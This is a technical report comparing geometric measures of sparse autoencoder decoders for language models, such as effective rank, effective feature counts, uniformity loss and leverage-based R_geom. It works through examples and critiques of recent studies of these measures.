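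Mathematicians use the name "Welch bound" for two results. *Sparse Signal Processing with Frame Theory* (2012) distinguishes the lower limit on the sum of squared cosines from the lower limit on coherence, which is the square root of the Welch floor. Tight frames reach the limit on the sum. According to *Geometry of the Welch Bounds* (2009), a set reaches the limit on coherence only if it is an equiangular tight frame, meaning a tight frame in which all pairs have the same absolute cosine. The triangle is equiangular but the four evenly spaced directions are not, so their coherence of 0.71 is above the limit of 0.58.

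### Why effective rank cannot count features

A decoder with n rows has at most n nonzero singular values, so no version of its effective rank can exceed n. Superposition starts when there are more than n directions, so effective rank can't measure how far the number of directions exceeds n. For instance, 768 perpendicular directions in a 768-dimensional space have an effective rank of 768 and no overlap. A tight frame of 76,800 directions in the same space has the same effective rank, with a hundred times as many directions as dimensions.

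A low effective rank is more informative than a high one because it shows that the decoder directions are concentrated in part of the space. But the language model may be the cause. If its activations fill only 400 of their 768 dimensions, an SAE can reconstruct them well without any directions outside those 400. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) studies this kind of low-rank structure by applying Roy and Vetterli's measure directly to activations.

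Bereska and colleagues wanted a count that could exceed n. They first tried an eigenvalue decomposition of the matrix that records how strongly latents are active together, but abandoned it because they reasoned that the matrix's rank could not exceed the number of neurons. That limit holds for the activations and for the codes of a linear encoder, but the codes of a ReLU encoder can exceed it. In the triangle SAE, activations along d_1, d_2 and d_3 produce the codes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which have rank 3 even though the activations have two dimensions. An eigenvalue count on the codes might therefore have been worth pursuing, but Bereska and colleagues switched to a simpler measure that uses no matrix.

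### Counting effective features

Their measure takes the total activation of each latent over many inputs and divides it by the total for all latents:

p_j = Σ_s z_{j,s} / Σ_k Σ_s z_{k,s}

where z_{j,s} is the activation of latent j on input s. The number of effective features is F = exp(−Σ_j p_j log p_j). The formula is the one Roy and Vetterli use, but with a share for each latent instead of each dimension, so F can be as high as m. Bereska and colleagues divide F by the number of neurons and treat a result above 1 as superposition.

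They tested the measure on 100 of Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, which represented 20 features of decreasing importance with five neurons. The fraction of inputs on which a feature was absent varied from 0.001 to 0.999, so some networks had much more superposition than others. For each network, they trained an SAE with 40 latents on 10,000 activations and compared its effective features with reference values that they derived from the toy network's weights, finding a correlation of 0.94. A competing measure, the sum of squared weights per neuron, worked on the toy networks' weights but failed on the SAE weights, where it gave values between 0.1 and 0.7 while the reference values ranged from 1 to 4.

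A correlation of 0.94 shows that F ranks toy networks well, but its values could still be wrong, because a measure that was always twice too high would correlate just as strongly. Bereska and colleagues recommend using F to compare networks rather than as a literal count.

Another of their experiments shows why. They trained networks with 64 hidden neurons on a set of parity problems, where the task limits the number of meaningful features, and then trained SAEs with between half and 16 times as many latents as neurons. With an L1 coefficient of 0.1 or more, F levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a coefficient of 0.01, F kept growing, which they attribute to splitting, and with a coefficient of 10 the SAE suppressed features altogether. For a language model, nobody knows in advance which coefficient is large enough to make F level off.

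Splitting a latent raises F but lowers the decoder's effective rank. Suppose an SAE has two perpendicular latents with equal total activation, so F and the participation ratio are both 2. If one of them splits into four latents that share its direction and divide its activation equally, F rises to 4, while the participation ratio falls to 25/17, or about 1.5. The language model hasn't changed, so it would be wrong to conclude from the higher F that it contains more superposition. The lower effective rank correctly indicates that the dictionary has become more crowded.

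Merging has the opposite effect on F, because a latent that combines two features contributes only one share. F also depends on the assumption that a latent's activation strength reflects its importance, and it counts latents that always fire together as independent. Bereska and colleagues list all of these as ways the count can fail.

Their interpretation of F as the minimum number of neurons needed to encode the features without interference is also doubtful. If three features have shares of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is low because two of them are rarely active, and F is only 1.12. Encoding all three without interference still takes three perpendicular directions.

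For one layer of the small language model Pythia-70M, the paper's text reports 5,600 effective features from 21,000 latents that were active at least once, but the figure caption gives 10,000 effective features for the same layer. The layer has 512 dimensions, so this is either 11 or about 20 features per dimension. Both counts are far above 512, the highest possible effective rank, but the discrepancy between them is another reason not to take F literally.

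### Stable and unstable latents

The most informative use of effective rank on trained decoders has been to study latents that change from one training run to the next. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on activations from layer 7 of GPT-2, where n = 768. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, with 64 active on each token. The runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in random initialization.

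For each latent in one SAE, Gerasimov and colleagues counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95 percent of those SAEs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 percent. About half of the latents were stable, 8 to 10 percent were unstable, and the average latent reappeared in 75 percent of the other SAEs. Shi and colleagues' survey reports higher agreement, 94 percent, for a different SAE. The sparsity rule may explain part of the difference, because only 0.3 percent of latents were unstable when Gerasimov and colleagues used an L1 penalty at a similar L0. Those SAEs explained less of the variance in the activations, 83 percent instead of 89.

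They then computed Roy and Vetterli's effective rank, with entropy over σ, for the columns of D in each group. A larger group tends to have a higher effective rank whatever its geometry, so they drew random subsets to make the groups the same size within each run, and averaged over 50 draws.

| Share of other runs in which a latent reappears | Effective rank / n | Effective dimensions out of 768 |
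|---|---|---|
| At most 1% | 0.587 | 451 |
| At most 5% | 0.649 | 498 |
| At least 95% | 0.808 | 621 |
| At least 99% | 0.804 | 617 |

The uncertainties are at most 0.006, so the gap between the groups is not noise. The unstable latents occupy 20 to 27 percent fewer effective dimensions than an equal number of stable ones. The absolute values are harder to interpret because they depend on group size. A set of 768 random directions in 768 dimensions would score about 0.8, and larger random sets would score higher, so a value of 0.8 for the stable latents does not by itself show that they avoid any part of the space.

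Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents occupy much the same region in every run, whereas the directions of pure noise would be expected to scatter widely and differ between runs. They took the leading singular directions of the unstable latents in one SAE and found that these captured nearly as much of the unstable latents in another SAE as that SAE's own leading directions did. They also trained a classifier to recognize unstable latents from their decoder directions alone, and it worked almost as well on an SAE from a different run as on the one it was trained on. For latents that reappeared in no other run, its F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) was about 0.73.

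Their explanation is that some of the model's features lie in a low-dimensional subspace where many different sets of directions reconstruct the activations about equally well, so each run learns a different set. To check that this could happen, they built artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known features, 80 pointing in general directions and 20 confined to one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. SAEs trained from different initializations recovered the 80 general features almost perfectly in nearly every run. Directions for the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time and matched the true features poorly, although the SAEs still found a similar subspace for them.

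The experiment shows that the mechanism can produce unstable latents, but Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that it produces all the unstable latents in GPT-2. Twenty features in a plane is also a much more extreme case than a group of latents with 450 effective dimensions. The researchers suggest that the low-rank region in a real model may come from the dimensional collapse of attention outputs, but they did not test whether the two coincide.

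The matching uses only decoder directions, which also limits what "stable" means here. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that two latents can have identical decoder directions and never fire on the same input, even when both SAEs reconstruct the activations exactly. A latent that reappears in all 95 other runs might therefore respond to different text in some of them.

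Gerasimov and colleagues have evidence that stable and unstable latents differ in more than geometry. Switching off stable latents damaged reconstruction and next-token predictions much more than switching off four times as many unstable ones, a ratio they chose because unstable latents fire less often. Automatically generated explanations mentioned a "substring" for 39 percent of unstable latents but only 11 percent of stable ones. So the crowded part of this decoder contains many latents for fragments of words, each with little effect on the model. Effective rank would not have shown this for the decoder as a whole, but it became useful once the latents had been sorted by another criterion.

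### Spectra by layer

An earlier study, *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025), examined the whole spectrum instead of reducing it to one number. It treated the decoder directions of SAEs for Gemma 2 2B as a cloud of points and computed the eigenvalues of the cloud's covariance matrix, which measure its variance along perpendicular axes. If the points came from a Gaussian distribution with no preferred direction, the eigenvalues would be equal apart from sampling noise. Instead they fell off roughly as a power law, with the i-th eigenvalue proportional to i raised to a negative power.

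A straight line fitted to the 100 largest eigenvalues on logarithmic axes had a slope of −0.24 at layer 0, −0.47 at layer 12 and −0.25 at layer 24. With a slope of −0.47, the hundredth eigenvalue is about 11 percent of the largest, compared with 33 percent for a slope of −0.24. If the eigenvalues followed the fitted lines exactly, the participation ratio of these 100 components would be about 71 at layer 12 and 93 at layer 0. The decoder directions are somewhat more concentrated in the middle of the model. However, the fit covers only 100 of the 2,304 dimensions in Gemma 2 2B's activations.

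Li and colleagues suggest that the middle layers may act as a bottleneck that compresses information into fewer components. The decoder's spectrum is weak evidence for this, because they found that the eigenvalues of the activations decay much more slowly than those of the decoder directions. Much of the concentration therefore seems to come from how the SAE distributes its latents. An SAE that splits features more finely in some regions than in others would produce a steeper spectrum even if the model used all its dimensions evenly. Li and colleagues do not determine where the power law comes from.

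### Which matrix a number describes

These studies apply similar formulas to different objects, so their numbers can't be compared directly. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), which introduces SAEs that choose their latents by matching pursuit, computes the effective rank of another object, the co-activation matrix ZᵀZ, where each row of Z holds the latent activations for one input.

| Source | What it analyses | Quantity behind the shares or slope | Upper limit on a count |
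|---|---|---|---|
| Gerasimov and colleagues | Decoder columns of one group of latents | σ | The smaller of n and the group's size |
| Li and colleagues | Centred cloud of decoder directions | Covariance eigenvalues | Reports a slope, not a count |
| *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* | Centred activations | σ | n |
| *From Flat to Hierarchical* | Co-activation matrix | Eigenvalues | m |
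| Bereska and colleagues | Total activation of each latent | Activation shares | m |

Centring alone can change the result a great deal. Computing a covariance matrix involves subtracting the average direction, which removes any component that all directions share. For the decoder with a shared component of 0.2, centring raises the participation ratio from 349 to about 733, almost the same as for random directions. Li and colleagues' spectra therefore can't show whether their decoders have a shared component, but an uncentred participation ratio would show it clearly.

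Dead latents can also distort the result. Suppose 8,192 live latents spread evenly through a 400-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional space, and another 8,192 latents died early in training and kept their random initial directions. The live latents alone have a participation ratio of about 380. Including the dead ones raises it to about 600, which makes the decoder look better spread than its live latents are. Measures based on activations, such as F or the effective rank of ZᵀZ, exclude dead latents automatically, but measures based on the decoder include them unless their columns are removed first.

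## What does a uniformity loss add, and where do the measures disagree?

A tight frame can contain exact copies, so a decoder can have full effective rank and the lowest possible mean squared cosine while half its latents are redundant. The uniformity loss looks like a way to close this gap, because it depends on how far apart two directions lie on the sphere. For unit-length decoder directions it is

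U_t = log [ (1 / (m(m − 1))) Σ_{i≠j} exp(−t‖d_i − d_j‖²) ]

where t is a positive number, usually 2, that sets how fast a pair's contribution falls with distance. Two identical directions contribute 1, two perpendicular ones exp(−2t), and two opposite ones exp(−4t). The loss is 0 if all directions coincide and becomes more negative as they spread out.

### A measure borrowed from contrastive learning

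Wang and Isola (2020) introduced the loss in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere* to explain contrastive learning. That method trains a network to map two altered versions of one image, such as two crops, to nearby points on a sphere, and different images to distant points. They proved that when each comparison includes very many other images, the standard contrastive loss splits into an alignment term, which is low when matching images land close together, and a uniformity term, which is low when the points cover the sphere evenly. U_t is a simpler stand-in for the uniformity term, and the uniform distribution minimizes both.

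The uniformity loss needs the exponential because any distribution with a mean of zero minimizes the average dot product. The signed mean cosine has the same flaw.

Of the 306 image encoders they tested, those with both low alignment loss and low uniformity loss classified images best. But when they fine-tuned one encoder for uniformity alone, its uniformity improved and its classification got worse. So a low uniformity loss alone did not indicate quality even in its original setting, where the points were representations of images rather than a network's weights.

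Liu, Lin and colleagues (2018) set a closer precedent for decoders in *Learning towards Minimum Hyperspherical Energy*, where they spread out the weight vectors within a layer. The energy they minimize is the sum of 1/‖w_i − w_j‖^s over all pairs of unit-length weight vectors. With s = 1, this is the Thomson problem from physics, which is to find how repelling electrons settle on a sphere. Elhage and colleagues found a related problem in their toy network. If all features matter equally, every stored direction has length one and the biases are zero, then reducing interference means arranging points on a sphere to minimize a slightly unusual energy function.

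Nobody appears to have published a value for the uniformity loss or hyperspherical energy of an SAE decoder, or to have trained an SAE with either. The decoder figures below are therefore calculated from the formula and are not experimental results.

### The loss in terms of cosines

For unit vectors, ‖d_i − d_j‖² = 2 − 2 d_i · d_j. Substituting this gives

U_t = −2t + log [ (1 / (m(m − 1))) Σ_{i≠j} exp(2t d_i · d_j) ]

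If every pair were perpendicular, the loss would be exactly −2t, or −4 for t = 2. The information is in the second term, the excess over −2t. For small cosines, exp(2tc) is about 1 + 2tc + 2t²c², and log(1 + a) is about a − a²/2. Keeping terms up to the second order gives

U_t ≈ −2t + 2t c̄ + 2t² (q − c̄²)

where c̄ is the mean signed cosine and q the mean squared cosine, so q − c̄² is the variance of the cosines. With t = 2 the coefficients are 4 for the mean and 8 for the variance.

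For random directions in 768 dimensions, c̄ is about zero and q is about 1/768, so the approximation gives −4 + 8/768 = −3.9896. Wang and Isola derive the exact value for uniformly distributed directions, −2t + log(1 + t²/a + t⁴/(2a(a + 1)) + …) with a = n/2, and the two agree to four decimal places. The approximation assumes small cosines, so it fails for copies, whose cosine is 1.

The loss mainly adds the term in c̄ to the earlier measures. In the decoder with 16,384 latents where every direction has a cosine of 0.2 with one common direction, the mean signed cosine is 0.04. This raises the excess to 0.170, from 0.010 for random directions. The excess is sixteen times as large, whereas q only doubles.

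The advantage depends on the signs, however. If half of the latents contain the common direction with a positive sign and half with a negative sign, the contributions of +0.04 and −0.04 average out and the excess is only 0.022. The mean absolute cosine, c_dec, is 0.044 in both cases. This weakness matters because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found both positive and negative mixing when the L0 was wrong. In their proof that mixing raises c_dec, a common feature adds γ_iγ_j to the cosine of latents i and j, where γ_i is the amount of the feature in latent i. The absolute value in c_dec keeps these products from cancelling, but the uniformity loss takes no absolute value.

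#### Pairs of a direction with itself

Wang and Isola give two ways to estimate the loss from a finite set. One averages over distinct pairs, as above, and the other also includes each vector paired with itself. Their lower limit, which is the loss for a uniform distribution, holds only for the second estimate. In the plane with t = 2, that limit is −1.58, but the three directions 120 degrees apart have a loss of −6 over distinct pairs.

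Including the self-pairs raises the loss by about 0.004 for 12,288 latents in 768 dimensions. Duplicating every latent in a random decoder of similar size changes it by only about 0.003, so the scores of two decoders are comparable only if both use the same estimator.

### Opposite pairs and duplicated pairs

Let e_1 and e_2 be perpendicular unit vectors in the plane. One dictionary contains e_1, −e_1, e_2 and −e_2, and another contains e_1 twice and e_2 twice. Each has six pairs of vectors, four of them perpendicular.

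In the first dictionary, the other two pairs have a cosine of −1 and contribute exp(−4) = 0.018 each to the average inside the logarithm. The average is (4 + 0.037)/6 = 0.673, and its logarithm is −0.40. Subtracting 4 gives a loss of −4.40. In the second dictionary, the other two pairs have a cosine of 1 and contribute exp(4) = 54.6 each. The average is 18.9 and its logarithm is 2.94, so the loss is −1.06.

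In both dictionaries, the mean absolute cosine and mean squared cosine are 1/3, the effective rank is 2, and the coherence is 1. Only a measure that keeps the sign of the cosine can distinguish them. The difference matters for an SAE because duplicate latents, unlike opposite ones, are redundant.

Liu and colleagues, by contrast, count opposite weight vectors in a network's hidden layers as redundant, so their half-space version adds the negative of every vector before computing the energy. This gives the same eight vectors for both dictionaries, so their half-space energies are equal. The half-space version would be the wrong one for finding redundant latents in a standard SAE.

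The ordinary loss distinguishes duplicate directions from opposite ones much less clearly in high dimensions than in the plane. In 768 dimensions, a dictionary of 768 perpendicular directions and their negatives scores −4.001, and one with two copies of each direction and no negatives scores −3.966. The gap is 0.035, compared with 3.3 in the plane, because each duplicated latent has one copy among 1,535 neighbours instead of one among three.

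### Sixteen copies of a basis

Most of the measures can give misleading scores for the same dictionary, even one of realistic size. Suppose a dictionary consists of 16 copies of the same 768 perpendicular directions, for a total of 12,288 latents. It represents no more directions than the space has dimensions, and 15 of every 16 latents are redundant. The table compares it with 12,288 random directions and also gives the scores of the two dictionaries in the plane.

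| Measure | Opposite pairs, n = 2 | Duplicated pairs, n = 2 | 16 copies of a basis, n = 768 | Random directions, n = 768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute cosine, c_dec | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.0012 | 0.029 |
| Mean squared cosine, q | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.00122 | 0.00130 |
| Effective rank, entropy over σ | 2 | 2 | 768 | 762 |
| Participation ratio | 2 | 2 | 768 | 723 |
| Uniformity loss, t = 2 | −4.40 | −1.06 | −3.94 | −3.99 |
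| Mean largest absolute cosine, ρ_mm | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Mean largest signed cosine | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.14 |

Each latent in the copied basis has a cosine of 1 with 15 of the 12,287 others and 0 with the rest. Both c_dec and q are therefore 15/12,287 = 0.00122, which equals the Welch floor for this size. All 768 singular values are equal, so every version of effective rank is at its maximum. The copied basis scores 24 times better on c_dec than random directions do, even though the random directions are all different.

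The uniformity loss does rank the two correctly. The copies raise the average inside the logarithm to 1 + 0.00122 × 53.6 = 1.065, for a loss of −3.94. But this is only 0.05 higher than the loss for random directions, and someone who saw −3.94 without a reference value would have no reason for concern.

Nearest-neighbour cosines clearly distinguish the copied basis from random directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that the squared cosine of two random directions follows a beta distribution. Under that distribution, the largest of 12,287 cosines is typically about 0.15, whereas in the copied basis it is 1.

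To illustrate the same problem, Liu and colleagues placed ten random vectors in three dimensions and minimized different objectives. Minimizing the usual orthogonality penalty, which pushes the Gram matrix toward the identity, tended to group the vectors, whereas minimizing the hyperspherical energy spread them out. The orthogonality penalty allows grouping because it depends only on the squared cosines, so a tight frame gets the same penalty whether or not it contains duplicate vectors.

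A second measure helps only if it fails in different cases from the first. *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) pairs an entropy-based effective rank with an overlap score normalized by the Welch bound, because rank doesn't account for angles. For a decoder, an overlap score based on squared cosines would do little to help detect duplicates, since a decoder made of copies of an orthonormal basis scores perfectly on both measures.

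### A criticism and a replacement

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking The Uniformity Metric in Self-Supervised Learning*, list four properties that a measure of uniformity should have and prove that the loss lacks three of them. Two of their criticisms concern redundant dimensions. If zeros are appended to every vector, the vectors fill a smaller part of the enlarged space, but the distances between them don't change. The loss therefore stays the same, since its formula doesn't include n.

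For a decoder, n is fixed, and the loss rises slightly when the directions occupy only part of the space. Confining 16,384 random directions to 400 of 768 dimensions raises it from −3.990 to −3.980. Its excess over −4 doubles, as does the mean squared cosine. The participation ratio falls from 734 to 390, which is much easier to notice and shows roughly how many dimensions the directions occupy.

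Their third complaint is that the loss changes when every point is duplicated. This is a fair objection for data, because two copies of a dataset have the same distribution as one. But a measure for latents should change under duplication, since duplicate latents are what one wants to find.

The replacement that Fang and colleagues propose satisfies all four properties and is a worse choice here for that reason. It is a distance between the points' distribution and a uniform one, calculated only from their mean μ and covariance Σ. In this report's notation, for unit vectors, it simplifies to

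√(2 − (2/√n) tr Σ^{1/2})

where the trace adds up the square roots of the covariance eigenvalues. Lower values mean a more even spread. For the copied basis the distance is 0.05, and for random directions it is 0.13, so the replacement prefers the dictionary that is fifteen-sixteenths redundant. When the columns of D average to zero, it depends on nothing but the singular values, which makes it another form of effective rank.

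### How t changes what the loss detects

When t is close to zero, the loss depends almost entirely on the mean signed cosine. Raising t gives more weight to the variance of the cosines and then to the closest pairs. At t = 2, one pair with a cosine of 0.5 raises the average inside the logarithm as much as 13 pairs with a cosine of 0.1. At t = 8, it is equivalent to about 750 such pairs.

Wang and Isola tried whole-number values of t from 1 to 8 and got their best results on images with 2 or 3. The temperature τ is a similar setting in a contrastive loss, where it enters as exp(cosine/τ). Matching the exponents gives τ = 1/(2t), so t = 2 corresponds to a temperature of 0.25 and t = 8 to about 0.06. According to *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* (2020), the temperature controls the balance between separating close neighbours and spreading all the points evenly.

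The next table shows how far the uniformity loss exceeds −2t for decoders with 16,384 latents in 768 dimensions. The value of −2t is −4 when t = 2 and −16 when t = 8.

| Decoder | c_dec | Participation ratio | ρ_mm | Excess, t = 2 | Excess, t = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 0.029 | 734 | 0.15 | 0.010 | 0.17 |
| One duplicated pair | 0.029 | 734 | 0.15 | 0.010 | 0.22 |
| Every latent duplicated | 0.029 | 702 | 1 | 0.014 | 6.30 |
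| Shared component, same sign | 0.044 | 349 | 0.18 | 0.170 | 0.79 |
| Shared component, mixed signs | 0.044 | 349 | 0.18 | 0.022 | 0.35 |
| Confined to 400 dimensions | 0.040 | 390 | 0.21 | 0.020 | 0.32 |

At the usual t = 2, the loss easily detects a component that all latents share with the same sign but detects duplicates poorly, the opposite of what its description in terms of distance suggests. At t = 8, duplicates have the largest effect on the loss, and near-copies also raise it. If each latent's partner had a cosine of 0.7 with it instead of 1, the excess would be 1.73, still ten times the value for random directions. At t = 2, the excess would be 0.011, almost the same as for random directions.

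For detecting redundant latents, ρ_mm remains the better choice because its value has a direct meaning, and the share of latents above a threshold shows how widespread the redundancy is. The participation ratio is the clearest sign that directions are concentrated in part of the space, but it can't distinguish a shared component from confinement to a subspace. The largest singular value can, because it is about five times the typical singular value when there is a shared component, but not when random directions fill a subspace evenly. The mean absolute cosine rises in both cases but does not detect copies.

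A single duplicated pair is hard to detect with any average over pairs. Its contribution to the uniformity loss equals that of all other pairs combined only when t reaches about 9.5. Hyperspherical energy is infinite when two directions coincide, but with s = 1, a pair with a cosine of 0.99 contributes only ten times as much as a perpendicular pair, which makes no visible difference among 134 million pairs. *Generalizing and Decoupling Neural Collapse via Hyperspherical Uniformity Gap* (2023) describes two alternatives to an average energy. One is the smallest distance between any two points, which for a decoder is equivalent to the largest signed cosine. The other is the determinant of a matrix whose entries are a Gaussian function of the distances between points. Two identical directions give this matrix two identical rows, so its determinant is zero. Both measures detect one duplicate,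 but neither shows whether there are more.

A high t also has a drawback known from contrastive learning. *Model-Aware Contrastive Learning* (2022) explains that a low temperature penalizes very similar pairs heavily and so has less tolerance for false negatives, which are pairs that the loss treats as different although they belong together. The latents for commas and periods might be such a pair in a decoder, if the model's own features for them lie close together. They would raise the excess at t = 8 just as two latents that had split one feature would.

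## What score would a dictionary get if it had learned nothing?

A mean absolute cosine of 0.03 is about what random directions give in 768 dimensions, but it is nearly twice the random value in 2,304 dimensions. Any measure of crowding should therefore be compared with a baseline. The simplest is a set of random unit directions with the same n and m, which represents a dictionary that has learned nothing. A stricter baseline is an SAE trained on a language model with random weights, because the SAE has been trained but the language model has learned nothing.

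### Random directions

A unit vector's squared components along n perpendicular axes add up to 1. If its direction is random, each squared component has the same average, 1/n. Any other decoder direction can serve as one of the axes, so the mean squared cosine between two random decoder directions is also 1/n, which is 0.0013 for n = 768 and 0.00043 for n = 2,304. For n this large, the cosine nearly follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/√n, so its mean absolute value is about √(2/(πn)), or 0.029 for n = 768 and 0.017 for n = 2,304.

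Neither average depends on m, so the rise in Shin and Kim's scores as they added latents reflects a change in the learned directions, not their number. Chance can't explain the rise either, because the mean absolute cosine of 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions varies by only about 0.000002 between draws. Almost any visible difference from the random value is therefore real, though its cause is hard to find.

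The largest cosine does grow with m. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso derive its distribution from the beta distribution of a single squared cosine, which has parameters 1/2 and (n − 1)/2. If F is the cumulative distribution function of that beta distribution, the probability that a direction's largest absolute cosine with the m − 1 others is at most x is

F(x²)^(m−1)

The table gives approximate values for random directions in 768 dimensions.

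| Latents, m | Mean absolute cosine | Mean squared cosine ÷ Welch floor | Mean largest cosine, ρ_mm | Coherence, μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.029 | 4.00 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| 16,384 | 0.029 | 1.05 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| 131,072 | 0.029 | 1.01 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.029 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.25 |

Multiplying the number of latents by a thousand raises ρ_mm by only half. The largest of m draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/√n is about √(2 ln m / n), so ρ_mm grows only with the square root of ln m. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give this rule of thumb without the factor of 2, which yields 0.11 for their benchmark. With the factor it yields 0.16, close to the 0.15 they report. The number of dimensions matters much more. For 16,384 latents, ρ_mm is 0.15 in 768 dimensions but about 0.086 in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, and even ten trillion random directions have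 a ρ_mm below 0.1 once n reaches about 6,000.

The third column shows why closeness to the Welch floor is weak evidence of good training. For random directions the ratio is (m − 1)/(m − n), which approaches 1 as the dictionary grows. A decoder with 131,072 latents could come within one percent of the floor without any training.

### Leverage and the best linear readout

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, make the same criticism of a different ratio. It starts from the problem of reading one latent's strength off an activation. Suppose someone does this by taking the activation's inner product with a vector g, scaled so that g · d_j = 1. Every other active latent i then adds g · d_i times its own strength to the result. The total squared cross-talk is

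Σ_{i≠j} (g · d_i)²

If g is the decoder direction d_j itself, this is the sum of the latent's squared cosines. A vector that leans away from the most crowded directions can do better. The smallest cross-talk that any g can reach is 1/h_j − 1, where

h_j = d_jᵀ (DDᵀ)⁻¹ d_j

is the leverage of latent j. The vector that reaches it is (DDᵀ)⁻¹d_j / h_j.

Leverage lies between 0 and 1 and measures how hard a direction is to rebuild from the other columns. If they can reproduce d_j, the smallest possible sum of their squared coefficients is h_j/(1 − h_j), which is small when the leverage is low. A latent with a leverage of 1 can't be rebuilt from the others. The leverages of all m latents add up to n. In the earlier example of three copies and one perpendicular direction, each copy has a leverage of 1/3 and the perpendicular direction has 1, for a total of 2.

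The ratio R_geom divides the average of this smallest cross-talk by the Welch floor:

R_geom = [n / (m(m − n))] (Σ_j 1/h_j − m)

For the three copies and the perpendicular direction, R_geom is (2/8)(10 − 4) = 1.5. The leverages have a fixed sum, so the sum of their reciprocals is smallest when they all equal n/m. R_geom is then 1, its lowest possible value, and it rises above 1 only when the leverages are uneven. If they differ only slightly, the excess is about m/(m − n) times the square of their coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean).

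R_geom can differ sharply from the raw cosines. For 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, the mean squared cosine is 23 percent above the floor, but R_geom is within 0.1 percent of 1. This is because the best readout corrects for chance irregularities in the decoder's spectrum. It also corrects for a shared component, which affects every latent equally, so the leverages stay nearly equal and R_geom stays at about 1. Borobia and colleagues point out that a dictionary made of copies of one basis also scores exactly 1.

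R_geom responds to uneven packing. If three quarters of 16,384 latents shared half of the 768 dimensions and the remaining quarter shared the other half, R_geom would be about 1.26. The ratio is also based on an ideal readout rather than the encoder that an SAE learns.

### Forty released matrices

Borobia and colleagues scaled every column to length one, then computed R_geom for 40 released matrices and seven random Gaussian matrices of matching shapes. The random matrices scored 1.0000 to 1.0005. Random matrix theory gives about 1 + 2/m for m random unit directions, which also fits the paper's smaller untrained codes. For 100, 200, 400 and 800 directions, the formula gives 1.02, 1.01, 1.005 and 1.0025, and the measured values are 1.0187, 1.0099, 1.0049 and 1.0025.

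All 40 released matrices scored higher than their random counterparts, between 1.0055 and 1.2018. The paper's introduction describes them as 40 published SAEs, but only 24 are SAE decoders, as the abstract correctly states. The other 16 are the down-projections of the language model LFM2.5-350M, which hold the directions that the model's neurons write into its activations. This count is consistent with the paper's description of its samples, where the smallest ratio of columns to dimensions is 4.5, since none of the SAEs has a ratio below 5.3. The mistake doesn't affect the range of scores, because both extremes come from SAEs for Qwen models. The lowest score among the down-projections is 1.0083.

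The layer affects the score more than the width does. An SAE for layer 17 of Qwen3-8B had the highest score, 1.2018, while one for the last layer scored 1.0178. The middle layers scored highest in all three sets of Qwen SAEs, but this pattern did not hold for the other models sampled at several depths. For one layer of Pythia-160M, SAEs with 5.3, 42.7 and 85.3 latents per dimension scored 1.0674, 1.0749 and 1.0734.

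The leverages of these three SAEs became much more uneven as the dictionary grew, with coefficients of variation of 0.276, 0.404 and 0.469. If the leverages differed only slightly, the last figure would imply an R_geom of 1.22. The actual value is far lower, so some latents in the wide dictionary must have unusually high leverage, and therefore much more room than average. These latents raise the coefficient of variation but hardly change R_geom, because it depends on the reciprocals of the leverages.

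#### SAEs trained on a random model

Random directions can't show whether the excess comes from the language model or from SAE training. EleutherAI, an open-source research group, has released SAEs trained on SmolLM2-135M and on a copy of that model with random weights, using the same data, recipe and ten layers for both. The SAEs for the random copy scored 1.0038 to 1.0065. The SAEs for the trained model all scored higher, and the lowest score among them was 1.0105, at layer 3.

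Borobia and colleagues are mostly right that the excess reflects what the model learned, but they go too far in concluding that the random copy "returns to the floor". Random directions of this shape would score about 1.0001, and the random copy scores higher, so training an SAE on a random model produces some unevenness. A random model's activations still depend on the input text, which gives the SAE some structure to fit. This unevenness could account for between a third and two thirds of the excess at layer 3, but at most about a fifth at the deepest layer, where the trained model's SAE scored 1.0319. Borobia and colleagues acknowledge that the result rests on a single pair of models.

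#### What the excess means in practice

Borobia and colleagues try to express the excess in more practical terms. They consider a linear probe that detects one latent by comparing a weighted sum of the activation's entries with a threshold, when up to s latents are active at equal strength. They prove that some combination of active latents must defeat every such probe if h_j is at most 1/2 and

h_j ≤ (s − 1)² / ((m − 1) + (s − 1)²)

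In the released matrices, this condition first rules out a latent at a value of s between 13 and 45, which is 4 to 40 fewer active latents than in random matrices of the same shape.

The abstract describes the random code as "still safe" in the gap between the two thresholds, but the proof doesn't support that, because the condition guarantees failure above the threshold without guaranteeing success below it. In one of the paper's examples, the condition predicts failure at 11 active features, but the measured limit is 4. The condition also describes a worst case that may never occur in real text. At the numbers of active latents these SAEs use, it rules out nearly every latent in the random matrices too, so the difference between the thresholds has no clear practical meaning.

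The paper acknowledges that it does not compare R_geom with reconstruction quality, steering or any other use of an SAE. It also notes that R_geom and the failure threshold both come from the leverages, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

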